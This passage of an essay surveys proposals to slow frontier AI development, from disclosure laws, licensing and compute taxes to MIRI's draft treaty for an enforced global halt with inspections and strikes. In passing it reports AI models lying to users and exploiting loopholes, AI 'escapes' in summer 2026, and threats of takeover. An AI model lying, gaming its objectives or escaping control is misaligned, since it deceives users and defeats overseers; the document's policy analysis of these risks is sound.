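When every company would be safer if all of them slowed down, but none dares to slow down alone, a state can require them all to do it. Carlsmith considers solving such problems a basic function of government. A law would also ease the antitrust problem, since companies that obey the same rule do not have to make agreements with each other.

Carlsmith compares AI with aviation, medicines, banking and nuclear power, where governments already regulate private companies closely. He argues that a company whose mistake could kill everyone should have to make the case for its system's safety in at least as much detail as an aircraft maker or a reactor operator does now. The company could not legally proceed until a neutral third party certified that the system met clear standards. Some people think governments already overregulate those industries, but Carlsmith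 replies that the stakes make AI an unusual case that should be judged on its own terms.

Enforcement would also rely on ordinary legal penalties. A company that defies a regulator faces fines, then a court order, and eventually police who can seize its machines. That is still coercion, but a company has no army, so nobody has to risk a war to make it comply.

American drug law developed through rules that built on one another. In 1906 Congress banned mislabelled medicines. In 1938, after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, it required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, it also required evidence that new drugs worked. Each later law relied on an agency that had grown under the earlier ones. But the sequence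 took 56 years, and Congress passed the stronger laws only after disasters. Anyone who expects an AI catastrophe within a few years cannot count on having that much time, or on the first disaster being small.

Regulators of aircraft and reactors also know a great deal about how wings and pipes fail, whereas an AI regulator would have to set standards for systems that their own developers do not fully understand. Even Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about domestic regulation in absolute terms.

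### Rules that inform and rules that restrain

Some rules only give officials information. Under a disclosure duty, a company publishes its safety plans or test results, but it can keep training whatever the results are. The duty slows the company slightly because staff spend time on the tests, and may slow it more if bad results lead customers, investors or legislators to act. Incident reporting works the same way after something has gone wrong. OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 both followed incidents, but they were voluntary, and a reporting duty alone would have required only a report.

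Information can also arrive too late. Some bills in Congress rely on regular reports for oversight, and Leicht asks what might go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027. Leicht adds that legislating becomes difficult if passing a bill takes longer than a generation of models. Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the general tendency of technology to change faster than the law, as Winter and Bullock explain in *Radical Optionality*.

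Licensing slows AI development most directly. A company may not train or release a model until a regulator accepts its safety case, so the regulator's doubts delay the model. The length of the delay depends on how much work the company can do in parallel. If it produced a new model every six months and had to stop work during a three-month review, each generation would take nine months. In practice, it would prepare its application during training and continue other experiments during the review, so it would lose much less than three months.

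A licence required only for release does not cover the earlier stages of development. Westover points out that a spy could steal a company's methods, or a nearly finished model, before any regulator had examined them. Companies might also release fewer models and run fewer risky tests to avoid a bad verdict, which would leave the public less aware of what AI can do. And because there are no agreed standards for a good safety case, officials could treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety.

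Liability slows companies without requiring an official to decide what is safe. A company that expects to pay for any harm it causes may test for longer or hold back a risky model. This incentive is weaker for the largest harms, because a company worth $1 trillion has at most $1 trillion to lose. A $50 trillion disaster would cost its shareholders no more than a $1 trillion one, and after human extinction nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit. Governments could partly correct this by requiring insurance, as the United States does for nuclear plants, because an insurer would want to examine the risk beforehand.

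A tax on computing power makes AI progress more expensive. Calero's version would apply below a hard cap, at a rate that rises with use. A flat tax is weaker because it causes one delay and little further slowing. Suppose a 25% tax leads a company with a fixed budget to buy a fifth less computing power. If the computing power it can buy doubles every year, the company reaches any given level about four months late and then grows as fast as before. A tax on deployment, such as one on revenue from AI services, would leave less money for the next model, but it would also make internal research more attractive relative to serving customers, which is the opposite of what supporters of research caps want.

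A data-centre moratorium is a temporary ban on building new sites. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national one in December 2025. Governors who campaigned on tougher data-centre rules won in the November 2026 elections in states including Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026). Much of the local opposition concerns electricity bills, water and noise, so moratoriums can attract voters who don't think about superintelligence. But a moratorium would start to slow AI development only after companies had finished the sites already under construction. Existing chips would keep running, and a company short of chips could divert them from customers to its research. Companies could also build abroad, where American inspectors would have less access.

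### The laws at the end of 2026

No American law on frontier AI gives officials a general power to stop a training run on safety grounds.

| Measure | Main requirement | Can officials stop a release? | Can officials stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, with incident reports due within 72 hours | No | No |
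| EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | Developers assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents | Yes, within the EU | Not directly |
| Paris Call | Signatories promise some outside testing and shared alerts | No | No |

SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must report a serious safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which is useful because those models would drive an intelligence explosion. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company that spends billions on data centres.

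California's legislature had first passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of severe harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, and the amendments removed the ban. The act takes effect in January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

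Since August 2026, the EU AI Act has allowed the European Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover and to require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers cover the European market, so a company could keep training models elsewhere and use them internally.

The EU has also amended the act to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Those duties mostly concern uses such as hiring, credit and medical devices, so the postponement does little to speed up frontier training. But it does show how easily a legal deadline can change, even after the law has passed.

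The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is weaker than any of these laws because it is a declaration. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

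### The fight over federal law

In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) reported that Congress had considered dozens of AI bills by September 2026. Congress had still passed no general law on frontier safety by early December. Much of the argument is about pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, it would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft also provided for twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech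 Times's *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a tougher Senate draft, reported in September. The draft would place a duty of care on AI companies, legally requiring them to take reasonable steps to avoid harm, and would let the federal government block unsafe models. It too would override state AI laws.

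*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which Anthropic's chief executive published on 30 November, outlines a stronger law. It calls for risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and broader measures to pace the frontier. Companies would assess a new frontier model each time they began to train it or use it internally. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Parekh compares the evaluators inside companies to the examiners whom bank supervisors post at large banks, and calls the combined powers close to a "license to train".

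The speed limit is a deployment lag, initially 60 to 90 days, that an agency could later extend. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that such a lag starting in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, with a wide range. Lifland generously assumes that the lag applies to every small improvement in a model.

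An official with the power to block training could abuse it to punish a company for its politics or to help a rival. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is so weak, but would still rather give the power to the government than trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits. Karpf (2026) has a related worry about self-regulation, noting in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. That is a reason to check whether Amodei's proposals favour Anthropic, though a legal power to halt Anthropic's own training seems unlikely to protect its lead.

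Amodei also wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states may exceed. That conflicts with the Trump administration's effort to curtail state AI laws. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and are preparing AI legislation, but Parekh notes that any bill still needs the president's signature.

### Whether any law has delayed a model

There seems to be no public case of SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU AI Act delaying the training of a frontier model. The clearest regulatory delays are older and come from data-protection law. In 2023, Italy's privacy regulator made OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT from the country for about a month, and Google postponed the EU launch of its Bard chatbot after questions from the Irish regulator. In both cases, people in Europe waited for a product while its developer kept improving it.

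No law required the delays of 2026, though fear of stricter laws may have encouraged them. Besides OpenAI's pauses, Anthropic put off pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay runs from November to January and lasts at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Delaying a training run can achieve little if research continues. Lifland's model suggests that Anthropic's six weeks would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

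The state legislators do not seem to think their laws are enough. In September they requested a pacing framework among the companies, which would make little sense if those laws already slowed development.

### Does one step lead to the next?

Today's laws do not slow training, so the case for step-by-step regulation depends on what those laws make possible later. Some of the strongest supporters of a halt also plan to get there in steps. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft agreement, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) call for a halt led by the United States and China that might last for decades. They do not expect governments to adopt it soon, so they include a staged plan for moving from the present situation to the full agreement. Because their plan has a fixed goal, they can judge each stage by whether it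 leads there, which a legislature cannot do if it passes whatever it can agree on this year.

Audits are probably the best example of a useful early step. Dean and Larsen argue that nearly every approach to pacing would benefit from verified compute disclosures. An auditor who already knows where a company's chips are and what they are used for could check compliance with a research cap, a deployment lag or a pause, so legislators could write any of these rules without first inventing a way to enforce it.

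Yet governments need not wait for perfect audits. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could make American companies slow down today with little setup, although preparation would make this cheaper and more effective. They would reverse the usual order, starting with a simple temporary pause and replacing it with finer rules as auditors learned to enforce them. They would also start with domestic rules and extend them internationally as early as possible. Slower American progress would slow Chinese companies too, since they would have weaker American models to imitate and less advanced methods to steal. Starting with a pause is safer if danger is close, but politicians would have to take the most expensive step first.

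Critics of incrementalism fear that weak rules will replace strong ones. Westover's doubts about safety cases reflect this fear, since a weak review could give dangerous work official approval. Legislators who have fought for years over a disclosure law may feel they have dealt with the problem. Pre-emption could also displace stronger rules by law, as the House draft would have done by blocking the state laws most likely to slow training.

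The American record so far fits both views. Governors blocked or weakened the stricter bills in California and New York and signed disclosure laws instead. But two years after the California veto, senators were discussing a power to block models, and the head of a leading AI company was asking for one. The disclosure laws may have contributed to this shift by making regulation seem normal. The break-ins and escapes of summer 2026 probably contributed more, which would fit the history of drug law.

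Delay is itself harmful if governments are losing the ability to act. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, MIRI, August 2026) examines how that could happen. Chips may spread to too many places to track. Better methods may let small, unmonitored clusters train dangerous models. A dangerous model may already exist, or people may come to depend on AI so heavily that politicians will not restrain it.

Barnett considers some of these changes almost impossible to reverse. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and its weights, at about a terabyte, fit on a portable drive. Once a company has trained a dangerous model, it cannot prove to a rival government that it has deleted every copy. Preventing the training is therefore much easier than containing the result, but a law that lets companies train anything as long as they report it does not prevent dangerous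 training.

Better methods also make fixed legal thresholds less effective over time. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls between threefold and sixtyfold a year. At the slowest rate, it would fall a hundredfold in about four years, and at the fastest, in little more than one. By then, a law that applies only above 10²⁶ FLOP would not cover some models as capable as those legislators meant to regulate, unless someone kept lowering the threshold.

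Nobody knows where the point of no return lies, and Barnett thinks governments may recognise it only after passing it. This is a strong objection to any plan that waits for evidence from one law before starting on the next. But Barnett mostly recommends early, fairly cheap steps: tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places, paying for monitoring technology, and requiring companies to report their capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware. Governments could also place permanent inspectors in AI companies, as the US nuclear regulator does at power plants. These measures would make a later halt easier, though they would not halt AI themselves.

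Barnett's argument therefore counts against some small steps and in favour of others. A useful early law leaves the government better able to stop a training run next year than it is now. SB 53 helps slightly, because officials learn about incidents and the risks of internal models. A compulsory register of chips would help much more. Rules about how employers use AI in hiring may be worthwhile for other reasons, but they do almost nothing to help the government stop a training run.

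Politicians may also act sooner than incrementalists expect. Leicht thinks Congress and the executive branch could be willing to constrain AI progress very soon, with or without a deal with China, as its speed begins to frighten people. If no careful method is ready, politicians will use a blunt one, such as shutting down a laboratory or two, banning new models, or telling chief executives that recursive self-improvement is now illegal.

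Leicht describes three kinds of methods worth preparing. Input limits restrict resources such as research computing. Safety gates require a company to meet certain standards before it continues. Speed limits allow only so much progress in a given time. Input limits are the most popular, but Leicht thinks that a lasting slowdown would need all three in sequence, and that practical problems make most versions almost unworkable today.

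Leicht also separates pacing from safety legislation, which could widen support for pacing. Somebody who dislikes detailed safety rules might still accept a slower pace, because it would give defenders time to react and make a government takeover of the industry less likely. Adding licensing, liability and audits to a bill that limits speed would give such people more reasons to oppose it. But officials cannot enforce a speed limit on companies they cannot inspect, so even the narrowest bill would have to include some audits.

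## The case that only an enforced halt removes enough risk

Licences, research caps and speed limits would let companies keep working towards superintelligence at a slower pace. Yudkowsky and Soares think everyone would still die, only later. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky contrasts AI with causes where partial success helps. Stopping one coal-fired power station, for example, makes the world slightly less warm a century later. He thinks shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people, because the remaining researchers would reach superintelligence after a short delay.

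If this is right, soft measures lose most of the benefit of a pause, which comes from not building superintelligence until somebody knows how to make it safe. A delay that ends before then gives people only a little more time to live.

### Five premises

MIRI's Technical Governance Team and the campaign group PauseAI share most of this argument. In full, it needs five premises:

1. A superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone, because nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the aims people intend.
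2. People would get no second try after the first such failure.
3. The danger would reach everyone on Earth, whoever built the system and wherever they built it.
4. Nobody can predict how much further AI can advance before it becomes that dangerous.
5. Solving alignment could take decades.

To support the first premise, Scher and colleagues point out that AI companies have failed at much easier problems. In 2025, their models still lied to users and exploited loopholes, despite the companies' efforts to stop them. The estimate of decades goes back to Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME, excerpted in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He noted that getting from the first ideas about AI to the systems of 2023 had taken more than 60 years, and thought making superintelligence safe could easily take half as long.

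Together, the premises imply that a ban must cover the whole world, begin well before anyone develops dangerous AI, and last as long as the safety research takes. It must also stop anyone who refuses to comply.

### Where each soft measure would fail

A conditional pause may start too late, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. *AI pause the case for ASAP* points out that the industry also cannot halt the moment somebody decides it should. Scher and colleagues add that waiting would make a halt more intrusive, because once a dangerous model exists, inspectors must also control how everyone uses it.

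A cap on research compute fails if alignment takes decades. Larsen and Dean hope their cap would gain about a year but doubt that this would be enough.

Chip-level mechanisms fail if even one capable developer can work outside them. Scher and colleagues would use such mechanisms in their agreement, but would not rely on owners to declare their chips voluntarily. Some owners would refuse, and the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. The owner of a hidden chip could also decline to install the new firmware.

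Domestic regulation doesn't bind developers in other countries. When asked about a proposed national ban on new data centres, Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from a data centre abroad. The campaign group ControlAI makes the same objection in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, naming the Chinese company Alibaba as one that openly aims for superintelligence. PauseAI warns in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* that a national pause could be worse than no pause if it let a less careful country build the first human-level AI. Licensing also faces Westover's objection that nobody knows how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe.

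MIRI also rejects two options that would use a great deal of state power. The *Summary* of its paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that an American national project would race to build superintelligence before anyone knew how to steer it, and would give other countries a reason to sabotage the project. It argues that the second option, in which countries deter one another with threats of sabotage, could escalate into war, and that countries might still build dangerous systems for economic reasons.

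These objections are strong against the view that a single soft measure would be enough, but weaker against starting with soft measures, which MIRI itself suggests. If a halt is not yet politically possible, MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development later.

### What MIRI's draft agreement would ban

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft agreement with fifteen articles. The United States and China would run it through an Executive Council, which other powerful states might join later, and a technical body would coordinate the monitoring.

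| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalent chips together | Only in monitored facilities |
| Running existing models on monitored chips | Free if inspectors can verify the use |

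An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would need permission. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, and about two years to reach the banned level.

The agreement would limit training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the level that GPT-4 was the first model to pass, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but inspectors can't estimate those before a run begins, as they can its compute. They set the limit below the scale they consider dangerous because better training methods could make smaller runs dangerous too.

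For a run in the monitored range, the developer would have to give the technical body supervised access to all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would then both have to approve the run in writing at the site, so each country would have a veto over the other's medium-sized training runs. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could exempt work that it judged safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, unless the United States or China objected.

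Countries would have 120 days to move their larger groups of chips into declared facilities. Companies could still own the chips and use them to run existing models for customers. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

PauseAI would set the compute limit ten times higher, at 10²⁵ FLOP, but would also pause any model that has more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or is expected to be more capable than GPT-4. By late 2026, the capability condition would stop practically all frontier training, however little compute it used.

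### From questions to air strikes

Under MIRI's draft, a country that suspects a violation first asks for an explanation. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If doubts remain, the Executive Council can order a "challenge inspection", and the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, require the violator to give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend what Scher and colleagues call Protective Actions.

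Protective Actions include sabotage with malware, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Any member could take them if it had credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence, or was about to, in violation of the agreement. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The member would have to act proportionately, publicly explain its targets and reasons, and stop once the threat was gone. It could not use the action to take territory or change a government, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

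These rules would also apply to countries that never joined and to countries that left. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but in that time it would have to give up or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment.

The limits on force look weakest between the United States and China, where a war would be most dangerous. The Executive Council decides by consensus and initially has only these two members. So China could apparently block an inspection of a Chinese site, and the United States could block a finding that an American strike was disproportionate. Each would then rely on its own spies and decide for itself whether to attack.

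PauseAI also wants a treaty with strong enforcement. It thinks that economic sanctions may be sufficient but that extreme cases might require military intervention.

Yudkowsky wants a threat so clear that nobody has to carry it out. A taxpayer who knows the law can pay and stay out of prison, and a government that knows exactly which actions the great powers will answer with force can avoid them. On one view, Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because Britain had worded its warnings too politely. In Yudkowsky's AI example, North Korea steals chips and builds an unmonitored data centre. Yudkowsky argues that the great powers should tell it to shut the site down and, if diplomacy fails, destroy the site with conventional weapons, even though North Korea may have about 50 nuclear bombs. Yudkowsky doubts that North Korea would use them, but would accept that risk. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*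 rejects violence by individuals, however, partly because other researchers and companies would carry on.

### Why research is harder to police than chips

A compute limit alone would not stay effective for long, because methods keep improving. If methods become three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then in about two and a half years one H100 could do what 16 can do today, and eventually home computers would become dangerous. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, as much as around two years of ordinary progress. Somebody might also find a way to build AI that needs few chips from the start.

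The draft would therefore restrict research into better general-purpose training methods, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check that such research had stopped. About half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. The draft would let anyone keep twice that capacity unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. In *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a stricter limit of about eight chips, but that would still be enough to develop the same half of the innovations.

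Research inspectors would therefore have to monitor what people are working on, which may be no more than an idea and a few pages of code, whereas chip inspectors need to know where chips are and what they are being used for. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of how many researchers matter, and lists 28 mechanisms that might help, warning that some may prove undesirable.

The milder mechanisms include interviews with researchers, and rewards and asylum for whistleblowers. Governments could also require researchers to submit their plans in advance and their papers before publication. More intrusive mechanisms include monitoring software on work devices, secured offices without personal phones, lie detectors, and search warrants from an international judge. Agents could run sting operations, offering researchers illegal work to see who accepts. Software would also scan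 requests to AI models, and the models' answers, for signs of forbidden research. Many AI companies already scan for other kinds of misuse, but they do not have to prove to foreign inspectors that they have scanned everything.

The law would deter some research even without surveillance. Scher informally guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most researchers and investors obey the law. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to test its ideas at scale, which would make it easier to find.

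Automating AI research makes secret projects much harder to detect. While people do most of the research, a secret project needs both experts and chips. Once AI systems can do the research, it needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. Monitoring AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring people, but AI systems are easy to copy and hide. In their 2025 draft, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were probably too weak to advance AI research much by themselves. That assumption is no longer safe, because AI does a growing share of the research at leading companies. A halt that began today would probably need some of the controls on everyday AI use that they had hoped to avoid.

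Scher acknowledges that bad actors could use these mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and is unsure how easily countries could verify a research ban.

### How supporters of a halt answer the dangers of enforcement

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement could enable authoritarian rule, because it centralises AI hardware, monitors training and tracks researchers. Their main answer is that unrestrained development is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control it, and they might be impossible to remove. They suggest narrow legal powers, controls shared among several countries, and transparency to prevent abuse of the agreement. They add that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict the publication of nuclear research.

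MIRI thinks the risk is relatively low if countries build the means for a halt together. It would be higher if the halt followed a national project that had given one state a decisive advantage.

The comparison with an unrestrained race leaves out soft measures, which might also make it harder for a few people to seize control, without requiring anyone to track researchers. It also fits awkwardly with halt supporters' belief that nobody knows how to build an obedient superintelligence, since nobody could then use one to rule the world. The comparison should therefore appeal most to people who expect alignment to be easier, and those people have less reason to want a halt.

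Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Can a technology really be stopped?* that a ban could be narrow, because most people do not own dozens of top AI chips and could go on using today's chatbots. But Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* distinguishes what a rule directly takes away from the state power that its enforcement may justify. America's ban on cocaine stopped people from buying the drug legally and also led to no-knock raids and stop-and-frisk searches. A narrow ban limits what people directly lose, but it does less to limit the growth of state power.

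As for war, Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* that a government that understood the danger would have no motive to cheat, since its own leaders would die too. They concede that a government might gamble if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Many leaders may see roughly those odds, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. Threats of force matter most for leaders who remain unconvinced, who are also the most likely to see a strike on their data centres as an act of war.

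### Does a halt make sense only if doom is nearly certain?

Many people who take the danger seriously still doubt the first premise. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a reviewer who accepts about half of Yudkowsky and Soares's case identifies two especially strong claims in their book. One is that a superintelligence would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and the other is that all existing plans to prevent this are clearly doomed. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also considers the book's central thesis unproven.

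Scher and colleagues try to make a case that doesn't depend on extinction being nearly certain, arguing that no other industry would accept even a 10% chance of it. That is a good reason to make large sacrifices, but it does not prove that an enforced halt is better than a softer measure, because enforcing a halt could also cause a catastrophe.

Suppose, for illustration, that a soft measure removes a third of the risk from AI and a halt removes nine-tenths. If the risk starts at 90%, the soft measure leaves 60% and the halt leaves 9%. The halt is safer unless enforcing it adds more than 51 percentage points of equally serious risk, which is hard to believe. If the risk starts at 10%, the soft measure leaves about 7% and the halt leaves 1%. The halt then loses its advantage if enforcing it adds about 6 points of risk, and reasonable people could disagree about whether the combined danger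 of a great-power war and a lasting tyranny is that large.

The claim that short delays are nearly worthless also depends on high confidence about how long alignment will take. If it will certainly take 30 years, one extra year achieves almost nothing. If it is equally likely to take any length of time up to 30 years, each extra year adds about 3 percentage points to the chance of finishing in time. Scher and colleagues themselves write that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. That is a much weaker claim than Yudkowsky's, and it leaves more room for measures that only delay AI development.

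### Who would decide that development is safe?

People who want AI's benefits will ask how a ban would end. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions, including several years of alignment researchers solving problems, agreement that their methods work, strong protections against misuse, and a cautious project under global monitoring. PauseAI would let development resume once there was broad consensus that people knew how to do it safely. In the meantime, its proposal would allow some approved training runs so that researchers could learn from larger systems.

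Yudkowsky and Soares distrust any body whose job is to approve such work. In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, they compare an international laboratory to a group of alchemists, who cannot turn lead into gold however well they cooperate. They also doubt that officials would keep refusing eager researchers for decades. NASA launched Challenger on its fatal flight after three delays, and the operators at Chernobyl had already attempted their disastrous test three times.

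That objection to an approval process is serious, but without one, safety researchers would have to work with old models and small new ones. The problems that most need study may appear only in more capable systems. Yudkowsky and Soares would invest in making adult humans more intelligent instead, which could take a very long time.

Scher and colleagues also caution against relying on AI systems to do the alignment research, because early systems may be too weak to solve the hard problems and stronger ones too dangerous to trust. Anyone who thinks some systems would be both capable enough to help and safe enough to trust will prefer to keep advancing AI under close supervision, as Plan A proposes.

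*What happens after we stop AI* compares asking for an exit plan before halting AI to deciding where to live before putting out a house fire. The comparison is reasonable for an emergency pause of a few months, but less convincing for a treaty that might last for decades, because governments would write the rules for ending it at the start. Under MIRI's draft treaty, either the United States or China could veto a higher training limit, so one government could keep the ban in force long after the other thought it safe to resume. Bostrom's worry that a pause could become permanent therefore applies to such a treaty.

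### Could a ban last for decades?

If a single failure anywhere would be fatal, a halt has to work almost perfectly. A ban with a 2% chance of collapsing each year would have about a 45% chance of collapsing within 30 years. Yudkowsky and Soares are encouraged that nobody has fought a large-scale nuclear war in the eighty years since the atomic bomb. But as Scher and colleagues note, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The world has survived those exceptions, but on this argument's premises it would not survive one country building superintelligence. Arms treaties of unlimited duration can also end, as when the United States left its 1987 treaty with Moscow on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it.

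Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement might not last as long as necessary. They foresee that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Leaders who expected to face that choice would have a reason to prepare for a race to build it while the ban was still in force, which would make the agreement more likely to collapse.

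Even so, a ban that collapsed after ten years would have delayed superintelligence by about ten years. The value of that delay would depend on whether researchers could study alignment properly during the ban, and on how large an overhang had built up by the end. The draft's restrictions on chip design and production would keep the overhang smaller, but its restrictions on training would make alignment research harder.

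## How much delay and safety the softer measures buy

Soft measures would delay AI development by far less than ten years. Published estimates range from a few days to about a year, and the two sides disagree first about whether such a short delay is worthwhile.

| Measure | Estimated gain | What the estimate counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining | Two or three days | Delay to dangerous capabilities |
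| Deployment lag of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 | About two months | Delay to full automation of AI research |
| 15% cap on research compute from January 2027 | About a year | Delay to an intelligence explosion |
| Halt in the United States alone | Six months to a year | Time until a Chinese company catches up |
| US–Chinese halt without global enforcement | A couple of years | Time until the next developer catches up |
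| Global halt | Possibly decades | Time until governments end it, if it holds |

Lifland's estimates of the pretraining delay and the deployment lag suggest that the measures closest to adoption would do little. The one-year figure comes from Dean and Larsen's proposal to cap capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute. They call a year "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover.

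The AI Futures Project's figure is rough but plausible. The group estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, according to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. If the same relation holds for cuts, a company that cuts research from 64% of its compute to 15%, a factor of 4.3, would take about 2.8 times as long to do the same research. Seven months of progress would take about nineteen, a delay of one year. Parrack's estimate, that 3.5 times the compute makes research 1.9 times as fast, implies that the same progress would take about fifteen months, a delay of eight. Both delays assume that every leading company keeps to the cap and that none buys more chips to make up for it.

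A year also looks better compared with the time a race would leave. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, MIRI's Scher warns that racing to beat China would give researchers only a couple of months to solve all the safety problems they might need to.

### How far behind are Chinese companies?

Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Few people are asking for such a pause, and Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* points out that PauseAI and Yudkowsky both want a halt that includes China. But the estimate still matters for soft measures, because American companies that slow down without China have only that lead to use up.

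The estimate fits the longer record. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven.

More recent measurements suggest a smaller gap. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, so the lag of open-weight models is a rough guide to China's position. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, reports that the gap peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024 and then shrank to between two and three and a half months. Later in 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, reports that it scored 55 on a widely used index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

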